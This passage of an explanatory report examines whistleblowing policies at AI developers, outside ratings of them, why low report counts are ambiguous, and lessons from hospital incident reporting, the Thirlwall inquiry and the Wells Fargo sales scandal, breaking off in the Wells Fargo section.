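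Two other passages, on disagreement and anonymity, could affect how many people report. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to pause and consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This may spare Compliance some reports from people who only lost an argument, but it may also discourage people who were right. In 2024 OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version omits that ban and says the company cannot access metadata that would reveal who wrote a report. A manager could still guess who wrote it from its content.

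AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and judged that the new one wholly or partly met eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI also welcomed OpenAI's decision to let all staff, not only those whose jobs deal with critical risks, use the anonymous line for concerns under California's SB 53. AIWI found no way in the policy to appeal against an outcome, no performance indicators for the channel and no promise of regular reports to the board. OpenAI may do some of this without writing it down, and SB 53 requires it to share reports with directors every quarter in any case.

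Despite this progress, AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern inside any AI company. It cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. In its piece on Anthropic, AIWI puts the share who did so at 75% for successful SEC cases in 2021. The advice could still keep some concerns out of a company's count of reports, because an employee who follows it may go to a regulator or drop the matter.

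### What other developers disclose

Outsiders can see much less of the other companies' arrangements, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's public code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and promises no retaliation, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Meta summarises its policy in a code of conduct but doesn't publish the policy. It is also drafting a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Those reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Here too, executives would be judging concerns about work they oversee.

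xAI has no public policy, though it says that employees are protected if they raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. The French developer Mistral says that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. Alibaba Cloud mentions reporting rules in a code of ethics, and the institute found nothing public from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Some companies seem reluctant even to discuss publishing their policies. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the policies published. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer the site's questions on the subject.

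### How outsiders grade the policies

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's policy on 29 criteria in five groups. It draws most of them from international standards and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and adds some specific to AI. It scores each criterion from 0 to 10, giving 0 if the company provides no information on it. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

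| Company | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Governance and quality checks | AI-specific provisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
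| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The order of the top three means little, because the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which OpenAI's policy does offer. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, almost level with the other two. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI read the same policy and listed a separate process for such complaints as missing. The difference may be because the institute counts companies' survey answers as well as their documents.

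Google has published no whistleblowing policy, and its score of 5.6 is based on what it told the institute. In 2026 it reported no changes since the previous year and skipped the detailed questions, so the score presumably relies on older answers. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The clearest change since 2025 is in what the companies publish. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said its whistleblowing policy was public, Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published its policy on the safety framework, while xAI did not return the 2026 survey.

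The score measures documents and companies' own statements, not what happens to people who speak up. Meta scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, yet it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The institute collects such cases under a separate heading on reporting culture, which has no numerical score. Its expert reviewers see this evidence when they grade overall governance, for which Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The evidence is mostly from disputes that became public, so a company that retaliates quietly would look better than one that ends up in court.

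*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has a criterion for speak-up culture, but it too grades what companies have written. A good mark is a reason to think a company has promised the right things, but only its staff can say whether a tester would believe those promises.

### Publishing a policy and publishing results

AIWI separates these two kinds of openness into levels. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the channel works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, the share that are anonymous, retaliation complaints and reporters' satisfaction.

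Level 2 is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, and the Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that do so. No leading AI company appears to publish such statistics. AIWI's table, drawn up before Anthropic published its policy, has a "No" at Level 2 for all six companies it covers. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, gave all nine companies it assessed zero for measuring how well their channels work. Some companies may collect figures but show them only to directors.

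AIWI argues that companies that do not measure these things probably do not take their channels seriously. That may be too harsh on a company that gets few reports and is not used to counting them. Companies also have a reason to hesitate to publish their figures, because the company that makes reporting easiest may receive the most reports and look the most dangerous.

Anthropic has come closest to the second level. In its December 2025 policy, it committed to ongoing monitoring of compliance and to internal and external reviews, a public commitment that AIWI says no frontier AI company had made before. Anthropic did not explain what it would measure. According to AIWI, it had also informally disclosed some information about the channel's use during a review of its safety framework with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If Anthropic published data on the channel's usage and outcomes,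 AIWI would count it as the first AI company to reach Level 2.

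## Why a low number of reports is ambiguous

Even if an AI company published figures showing that staff filed 12 safety reports last year, down from 30 the year before, nobody could tell from them whether the company had become safer or its staff had become more reluctant to report. This is the inversion problem, and directors face it as much as outsiders do.

### The reporting formula

The number of reports a company can expect in a year depends on how many people it employs, how many concerns they have and how many of those concerns they report:

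expected reports = headcount × concerns per person × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the share of their concerns that staff raise through a channel whose reports the company counts. The company knows its headcount and the number of reports, but it cannot directly observe how many concerns staff have or the reporting probability.

Suppose the 1,000 staff at a company develop 60 safety concerns in a year and report half of them, so the company receives 30 reports. The next year, it trains a more dangerous model, and the number of concerns doubles to 120. But someone who objected to the last release has since missed a promotion, and colleagues suspect the objection was the reason, so staff report only 10% of their concerns. The company receives 12 reports, 60% fewer than the year before, while the number of unreported concerns has risen from 30 to 108.

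Chance would not explain a fall of this size. If the company could still expect 30 reports a year, a year with 12 or fewer would occur about once in 6,000 years. The board can therefore be confident that something changed, but it can't tell from the count what changed. The count would be the same if 12 concerns arose and staff reported all of them, or if 1,200 arose and staff reported one in a hundred.

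Thirty reports per 1,000 staff is a realistic rate for a hotline that takes complaints of every kind. The *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) from NAVEX, which supplies the software for Anthropic's channel, covers 2.37 million reports at organisations with about 77 million employees, or about 31 per 1,000. Reports about the safety of AI models alone would presumably be much rarer. NAVEX describes internal reporting systems as one of the clearest indicators of whether employees trust their employer. That would be right if the number of concerns per person stayed roughly constant, because changes in the number of reports would then reflect changes in willingness to report.

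### What a silent quarter reveals about a team

A board may care most about one team, such as the people who test models for biological risks. A small team may average less than one report per quarter, so a quarter with none is not unusual. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the chance of no reports in a quarter is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number.

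Suppose a team is one of three kinds. A fearful team averages four concerns a quarter and reports 5% of them. An open team also averages four but reports half. An untroubled team averages 0.4 and reports half. Before the quarter starts, the board thinks the team is probably open.

| Kind of team | Concerns per quarter | Reporting probability | Expected reports | Chance of a silent quarter | Board's belief before | Board's belief after a silent quarter |
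|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 40% |
| Untroubled | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 40% |
| Open | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% | 60% | 20% |

The last column is each earlier belief multiplied by the chance of silence for that kind of team, scaled so that the results add up to 100%. The silent quarter is good evidence that this isn't an open team with many concerns. But it raises the other two possibilities equally, and one is the best case for the company and the other the worst.

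More silent quarters wouldn't help the board distinguish a fearful team from an untroubled one. After a second silent quarter, the board would assign a probability of about 48% to each and 4% to the remaining possibility. The first two would still be equally likely after ten years of silence.

In this example, the silent quarter doesn't change the expected number of unreported concerns. Averaged over the three kinds of team, it is two both before and after the quarter. The exact tie is a coincidence of these numbers, but it shows how the reassuring explanation for silence and the alarming one can cancel out. To tell them apart, the board needs evidence beyond the reports themselves, such as a staff survey, about how likely staff are to report a concern.

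### Why people keep concerns to themselves

Research on employee silence comes mostly from ordinary workplaces, so it is a better guide to the causes of a low reporting probability than to its size at an AI company. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their superiors even though they thought it important. Their reasons included:

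- a fear that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer (12 people);
- a fear of damaging relationships they relied on (11);
- a belief that speaking up would change nothing (10);
- a fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion (9);
- a wish not to embarrass or harm someone else (8).

The order of the reasons means little, because each was given by only one more person than the next. The interviewees were also part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so the 85% may not hold elsewhere. Still, the list suggests that a ban on retaliation deals with only part of the fear. Colleagues may still find a tester tiresome for objecting to a release, even if the company forbids managers to demote the tester for it.

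Fear can also spread without any retaliation. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue that silence is often collective, because strong forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account of the same work, describes how employees form their beliefs from limited and often second-hand information. If someone dissents and soon after misses an expected promotion, colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason. Even if they are wrong, they become less likely to report problems. Senior managers may take the silence as a sign of agreement and success.

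Shared silence also lowers the chance that anyone reports a problem. Suppose five testers notice the same fault and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 67% if they decide independently, but only 20% if they take their cue from each other, so that all speak or none does. Milliken and colleagues found some evidence of such shared silence. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew of the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

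Employees who stay silent because they think speaking up is futile need a different remedy from those who stay silent out of fear. SIOP's *The Bridge*, from an American society of workplace psychologists, notes some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan combined the results of earlier studies and then followed employees for six months. Psychological safety was more strongly linked to how much people held back, and the belief that they could make a difference to how much they spoke up. A company that protects people who report concerns but never tells them what it changed may therefore still get few reports.

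Sherf and colleagues also found that speaking up and holding back are only weakly related, with an average correlation of −0.15. If they were opposites, the correlation would be close to −1. At −0.15, how much a person speaks up accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. A team that raises many small matters may be keeping quiet about a large one, so even a high number of reports is poor evidence that staff are withholding little.

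Some people keep quiet without feeling afraid or weighing up the consequences. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, of beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. Survey measures they developed for five of these beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known factors could. One of the beliefs is that an employee should not raise an issue without proof or a clear solution. This is reasonable in much office work, but it could be dangerous in a testing team. A tester who sees one strange result two weeks before a release has neither proof nor a solution, and by the time there is proof, customers may have the model.

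Knoll, Neves and colleagues later tested these ideas in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, a survey of 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. They found that such beliefs are partly shared within teams, with team membership accounting for about 23% of the variation. People in teams that rated their manager as more open reported less silence, both from fear and from a sense that nothing would change. A good climate for speaking up across the whole organisation had a weaker link with silence from futility and no clear link with silence from fear. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it could not establish that open managers cause people to speak. But if the probability of reporting varies this much between teams, a company's average reporting rate could look respectable while the team with the most dangerous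 work reports almost nothing.

Staff may also fail to recognise that they have something to report. An engineer who doesn't realise that a test result is dangerous has no concern, so the danger doesn't enter the formula. If an engineer is worried but doesn't file a report because they think the hotline is only for fraud and harassment, the reporting probability falls. It also falls when an engineer mentions a worry to a manager who keeps no record. Explaining what a channel is for may help in the last two cases, but the first requires better training in the risks themselves.

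The effect of loyalty on speaking up is harder to predict. Hirschman expected attachment to an organisation to make people more inclined to speak, but attachment to particular people can have the opposite effect. Milliken and colleagues interviewed a woman who would not go over her boss's head because she liked him and thought he would feel she was informing on him. A chemist at a biotechnology firm said managers valued loyalty above everything and held critical remarks against people. Where staff understand loyalty as agreement, the most committed employees may be the least likely to speak up.

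Employees may also stay silent because speaking up could lose them money. One interviewee raised a concern about company policy, heard that he was becoming a troublemaker, and dropped the matter because he could not afford to risk his job. Employees of a frontier developer may have much of their wealth in its shares as well as a salary to lose. Even without exit terms like OpenAI's old ones, a report that delays a release could reduce the value of those shares, both for the person who files it and for colleagues, who might resent the loss.

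### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, the business professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch write that compliance officers told them many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. They point out that a company can easily reach that goal if employees don't know about the reporting channel or don't feel comfortable using it.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether a high number of reports is a bad sign. They analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, on matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. The data came from NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch did not see names or the text of the reports,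 but they knew how much information each contained and how management had handled it. They counted a system as more active if it received more reports, the reports contained more information and management reviewed them more often.

Companies with more active internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits, when they should have faced more if the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an earlier version of the study, with more than 900 companies. Companies that were one standard deviation more active in their use of the system had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average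 company and one more active than five out of six others. The published article also links a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

The 2018 version found no evidence that active internal reporting systems were associated with more reports to regulators. This should ease the worry that encouraging staff to raise complaints internally will lead them to go to outsiders as well.

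Stubben and Welch think this is probably because managers learn about problems from reports early enough to fix them. In terms of the formula, the companies with many reports seem to have differed from the rest more in how willing their staff were to report than in how much was wrong. But hotline use was not randomly assigned. Companies that used their hotlines actively also tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. A well-run company might both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, even if the reports themselves made no difference. Statistical adjustments can help account for such differences between companies, but only for those that have been measured.

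The NAVEX white paper *Hotlines and Headlines* draws too strong a conclusion from the link between internal reporting and lower fines. It claims that even a modest increase in internal reporting could save up to $8 million, but that would follow only if the additional reports caused the fines to fall. A company that pressed its staff to file more reports and then ignored them would have no reason to expect the saving.

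The link is also too weak to settle what a count means at any one company. On the one-year figures, a company with 100 pending lawsuits would have about 96 if its hotline use were one standard deviation higher. A board can't use that average across hundreds of companies to work out whether its own 12 reports reflect safety or fear. Harassment and theft lead to lawsuits fairly often, so researchers can check reports against later events, but AI companies have no similar history of catastrophes to check against.

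### When more reports mean more danger

More reports are not always good news. Stubben and Welch contrast two explanations for an increase, that a company has more problems or that it has become better at noticing the problems all companies have. Their results favour the second, which is plausible for harassment or theft at large, established companies, where the underlying level of trouble may change slowly. It is less plausible for an AI company whose models become much more capable within a year. If reports there rise from 30 to 60, staff may have become more willing to speak up, but they may also have twice as much to worry about.

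One event can also produce many reports. If 20 people object to the same release, the count rises by 20 although only one decision is in dispute. Counting events separately would show this, but the board should keep both figures, because an objection shared by 20 people who know the model deserves more attention than an objection from one.

Clusters like this also make silence less informative. The open team in the earlier example averaged two reports a quarter and filed none in 13.5% of quarters. If its reports arrived four at a time, after an event that happened every other quarter on average, it would still average two a quarter but would file none in 61% of quarters. A silent quarter would then lower the board's confidence that the team was open by only about 7 percentage points, from 60% to 53%.

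Changes to the reporting channel can also affect the number of reports. For example, OpenAI's 2026 policy lets Compliance review objections that the previous policy sent elsewhere. An increase in reports under the new policy might not reflect any change in the models or in staff's willingness to speak up. Hiring also affects the number, but a board can correct for it by looking at reports per employee.

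A fall in reports can mean that staff have fewer concerns. Suppose the company with 1,000 staff fixed the causes of most of its safety concerns, so that they fell from 0.06 to 0.024 per person, while staff remained as willing to report as before. It would receive 12 reports, the same number as when concerns doubled and staff became much less willing to report. A board that treated every fall as a sign of fear would therefore blame managers even when they had made the company safer.

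## What hospitals learned from counting incident reports

A low number of incident reports can mean that a workplace is safe or that staff are afraid to report problems. Hospitals have spent decades looking for evidence to tell the two apart. Researchers have compared millions of reports with death rates, lawsuits and staff surveys. American inspectors have gone further by reading patients' records to find harm, then checking how much of it staff had reported.

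An incident report is a short account, usually on an electronic form, of something unintended that harmed a patient or could have done so. A nurse might file one after giving the wrong dose, or a pharmacist after catching the mistake before the patient takes the drug. Any member of staff can report, and they record how much harm resulted, from none to death. The hospital's risk team reviews the reports. English hospitals also sent them to a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, which a newer service has since replaced.

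Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5,879,954 of these reports, which English acute hospitals had filed over a decade. The people reporting judged that 70.3% of the incidents had caused no harm and that 0.9%, or about 53,000, had caused severe harm or death.

Most hospital incident reports describe an event that has already happened, while a safety concern at an AI company is often a belief about what a model might do. Reporting a wrong dose is also easier than telling a manager that a release is dangerous, though it may still be hard for the nurse who made the mistake.

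### Edmondson's eight nursing teams

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, joined a research project on medication errors. Trained medical investigators measured errors in each hospital unit, while she surveyed staff about their manager and how well they worked together. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors.

Edmondson found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. Across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. Her explanation was that a detected error rate depends on at least two things, the errors people make and their willingness to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences. Errors made and willingness to report them are two of the factors in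 the reporting formula.

To find out how the units differed, an assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed them and interviewed staff. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes. Because wards in the same hospital could differ widely, Edmondson thought the differences arose within small groups, typically of four to 20 people.

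The investigators were independent of the wards but still relied partly on what nurses told them. An outside count can therefore also have the inversion problem if it depends on staff being willing to talk.

With only eight units, even a correlation of 0.75 between good leadership and detected errors would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.95. The best-led units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would give nurses more chances to make a mistake. The study is better evidence that a high error count can come from openness than that it usually does.

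### Reporting rates across English hospitals

The national database let researchers look for the same pattern in many more places. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared the reporting rates of acute hospitals in England with other measures of safety. Hospitals with higher rates tended to have better staff-survey answers about safety culture and better ratings for managing risk. Reporting rates had no apparent link with standardised mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients like its own.

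Howell and colleagues also found no significant link between reporting rates and mortality, patient satisfaction or hospital size. But hospitals that filed more reports faced fewer litigation claims per bed, which fits Stubben and Welch's results for American companies. Reporting rates were higher where staff said the hospital kept reports confidential, told them about incidents and gave feedback. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.26, so each answer accounts for only about 3% to 7% of the variation in reporting rates.

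High reporting therefore does not look like a sign of danger here. But the hospitals with the most reports did not have fewer deaths, so we cannot conclude that they were safer. Mortality is a crude measure of safety, because most incidents harm nobody and most hospital deaths have little to do with mistakes.

Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is. One reason is that different staff report different things. Doctors reported more incidents that caused harm than near misses (mistakes caught in time), whereas hospitals recorded the most near misses in pharmacies. A hospital could therefore move up or down a ranking because a different group of staff had started reporting.

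### Checking reports against patients' records

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used a more direct method. Its reviewers examined the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They listed the harmful events each patient had suffered in hospital, then asked the hospitals which of these their own systems had recorded.

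HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008. According to the trade news site Fierce Healthcare, all 189 hospitals in the review had such a system and relied on it heavily to track problems.

Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes a second comparison, published in 2025, which used patients discharged in October 2018. The hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events, and 49% of these were missing from their systems. The inspectors could not tell whether another 16% were missing.

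| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| What counted as capturing an event | An incident report | An incident report or a record in another surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | About 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

The rise from 14% to about 35% is not good evidence that staff became more willing to report, because the second study also counted events that other surveillance systems detected. HHS OIG's overview of its work on the subject, *Adverse Events*, describes the later results as similar to those from more than a decade earlier.

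Events most often went unreported because staff did not think they needed reporting. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators said this was the reason for 61% of all harm events. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but did not report this time. In the later study, staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and in 18% the hospital did not usually record such events.

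Fear may play a larger part than these figures indicate, because the 2012 explanations came from administrators, who might not know that a nurse had kept quiet out of fear of the ward manager. Even so, much of the underreporting seems to come from how staff define an incident. A hospital could forbid retaliation and still miss most harm if its staff saw a bedsore or a bad reaction to a drug as a normal part of being ill.

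Hospitals also took little action on the events they recorded. In 2012 the inspectors found that reports had led to few changes in hospital policy or practice. In 2025 they found that hospitals had investigated few of the events they captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers the 94 captured events in the later sample. Rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to state authorities or to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, but the hospitals had reported only five.

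An independent count like this supplies the figure missing from the reporting formula, which is the number of harm events. Suppose two hospitals of the same size each receive 140 reports of harm in a year, but a review of records suggests that 1,000 harm events took place at the first and 280 at the second. Staff would then have reported 14% of the events at the first hospital and 50% at the second.

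Reviewing records takes a lot of clinicians' time, and reviewers cannot find an event that left no trace in the notes. They also count some harm that nobody could have avoided, so the 14% is the share of harmful events that staff reported, not the share of mistakes they reported. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, nearly half of the events in the October 2008 sample were preventable.

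### High reporting and low harm

Health officials in England had begun to treat a high number of reports as a good sign before most of this evidence appeared. The National Patient Safety Agency, which ran the national database, told hospitals in a bulletin that high and consistent reporting tended to go with other features of a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009). In March 2009 the agency began publishing a summary of each hospital organisation's reports, partly to encourage more reporting.

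On this view, the best pattern is many reports but little harm, because it suggests that staff are catching problems early. But a hospital can easily improve its figures without making any patient safer. If 10 of its 1,000 reports are about severe harm, its severe-harm share is 1%. It can halve that share by persuading staff to file another 1,000 reports about trivial matters, or by grading five of the severe cases as moderate.

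Incident forms also don't work well for raising concerns about a colleague or a manager. English hospitals have Freedom to Speak Up guardians for such concerns. Staff can approach a guardian, who is outside the usual management line, in confidence, and the guardian is supposed to make sure that someone deals with the concern. Robert Francis, a barrister who had led an inquiry into poor care at a hospital in Stafford, recommended the role in a 2015 review of whistleblowing in the National Health Service (NHS).

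The scheme has not produced lasting confidence. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a law firm's account of a recent public inquiry, says that many guardians lack enough protected time for the work and that the speaking-up score in the 2025 NHS Staff Survey was the lowest in five years. The survey can help boards interpret the number of cases that guardians receive. If cases rose while the score fell, a board could not take the increase as a sign of growing trust.

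### The warnings at the Countess of Chester Hospital

Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse whom juries later convicted of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. Lady Justice Thirlwall's inquiry examined how the hospital responded to their warnings, and she published her report on 15 September 2026. The inquiry did not reconsider the verdicts, which Letby's lawyers dispute. They have applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal.

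Consultant paediatricians repeatedly raised credible concerns, and the inquiry found that senior managers failed to act on them. The hospital moved Lucy Letby to administrative work in July 2016 but did not ask the police to investigate until May 2017, partly out of concern for its reputation. LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved* reports that the reviews the hospital's leaders commissioned in the meantime did not address whether someone was deliberately harming babies.

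Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby’s hospital could have prevented some baby deaths* reports that the hospital investigated doctors who had spoken up, as part of a grievance Letby had brought, and told three consultants to apologise to her. The hospital had a Speak Out Safely policy, but the inquiry found that managers did not use it properly.

Mondaq's *Learnings For Local Government From The Thirlwall Inquiry* reports that some staff kept quiet because they thought they needed "actual evidence". The inquiry rejected this belief and said that managers must act once someone reports a suspicion of harm in good faith. Detert and Edmondson found that employees in ordinary companies also believed they needed evidence before speaking up.

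The hospital's formal records were little help. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* lists sudden deteriorations that staff did not record and deaths whose severity they graded too low. A hospital that does this will show less harm among its reports and so look better on the measure that officials had come to favour. The hospital did not add the neonatal deaths to its risk register until July 2016, a year after the problem had become apparent, and it scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients.

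The board did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths in 2015 and 2016, though the rise in mortality was enough to justify an investigation much earlier. A death appears in the figures even if no one is willing to accuse a colleague. The figures alone could not have shown the directors that a person was responsible, but they would have given them a reason to ask the consultants what was happening.

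Several recommendations in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* address this failure. By 31 March 2027, every hospital trust should have board-level monitoring of all deaths of babies and children, and a predetermined route for reporting worrying trends to senior management. Each hospital with a neonatal unit should also name someone to report to the board on its data at least every six months, and immediately if the data show that urgent action is needed.

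The inquiry also calls for a one-page protocol for suspicions of deliberate harm. It would require managers to act at once on any concern raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it or the person raising it was unsure. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement.

### What carries over to AI companies

The easiest lesson to transfer is that staff need to know what to report. If hospital staff did not think of most unreported events as reportable, an AI company should not assume that fear explains all of its own missing reports. It could give testers a list of examples, such as a skipped test, an unexplained result or a safeguard switched off to save time.

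An AI company could also use the inspectors' method. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of test logs and release records, list the problems a competent tester should have reported, and check how many staff did report. If staff had reported 10 out of 40, the best estimate of the reporting rate would be 25%, with a plausible range of about 13% to 41%. That estimate is imprecise, but a board couldn't estimate the rate at all from the number of reports alone.

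The method works only for problems that leave a record and that reviewers can agree on. Doctors can usually agree from a patient's notes that the patient had a bad reaction to a drug, but experts may disagree about whether test results show that a model is too dangerous to release. A tester's private doubt about the release decision also leaves no record for reviewers to check. The 14% figure from American hospitals can't be used to estimate the figure at an AI company.

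The larger difference is that AI developers have fewer comparable events. Hospitals give drugs to similar patients every day, so they can compare wards and years, and even rare harms add up to thousands of cases across a country. An AI developer may release a handful of major models in a year, each different from the last. It might record enough failed tests or security lapses to follow a trend, but not enough serious harms to learn whether teams that report more later cause fewer. Its teams are also harder to compare, because a team that tests for biological risks has different safety concerns from one that maintains servers.

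Harm to a patient also tends to appear in the hospital's own records within days, while harm from a released model may happen months later, far from the company, and never come to its attention. An AI company's board therefore has no equivalent of the neonatal death figures, which could have alerted directors in Chester even if every consultant had stayed silent, and it depends more on staff speaking up than a hospital board does.

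The inquiry's rule about suspicion doesn't depend on statistics, but AI companies would need to adapt it. Moving a nurse to other duties during an investigation protects patients quickly, though it is hard on a nurse who has done nothing wrong. AI staff disagree about releases all the time, and a company that stopped work at every objection would release very little. A closer equivalent would be a short delay when someone raises a concern about severe harm, such as the tester's virus result, while someone outside the release team checks the concern.

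## Employee warnings before the Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank scandals

Unlike the hospital board in Chester, the directors of Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, routinely received figures that could have alerted them. From 2005, regular reports showed them that cheating on sales was the most common subject of internal complaints, yet the bank kept its sales targets until 2016. Employees at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reported misconduct years before an official inquiry criticised the bank. At both banks, the warnings stalled before anyone with the power to act on them did so.

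Wells Fargo's branch network, the Community Bank, set its staff sales targets for products such as checking accounts and credit cards. Its executives wanted every household to have eight of these products. Employees who fell short could lose bonuses or receive poor reviews, and some met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Some also moved a customer's money into the new account without permission, so that the customer appeared to be using it. The bank called this simulated funding. In September 2016, two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles imposed penalties totalling $185 million.

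Two reviews from April 2017 trace what happened to the warnings at Wells Fargo. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* gives the findings of its independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, reviewed its own supervision of the bank in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo*.

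Both institutions were reviewing their own conduct. According to a California State Assembly briefing, the four directors who led Wells Fargo's investigation included the chair of the board's Risk Committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objects that their report largely ignores the board's central role. The directors do concede that they should have demanded more concrete plans from management and pushed harder to replace the head of the Community Bank, Carrie Tolstedt.

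### The memo of August 2004

Wells Fargo's investigators dealt with 63 cases of "gaming" in 2000, in which staff manipulated or misrepresented sales to earn bonuses or meet targets. By August 2004, they expected 680 cases for the year. The number of employees who lost their jobs over gaming rose from 21 to a projected 223. In one Colorado branch in 2002, almost everyone had taken part. The bank's insurance normally required it to dismiss them all, so it obtained an exception to avoid losing most of the branch's tellers and bankers.

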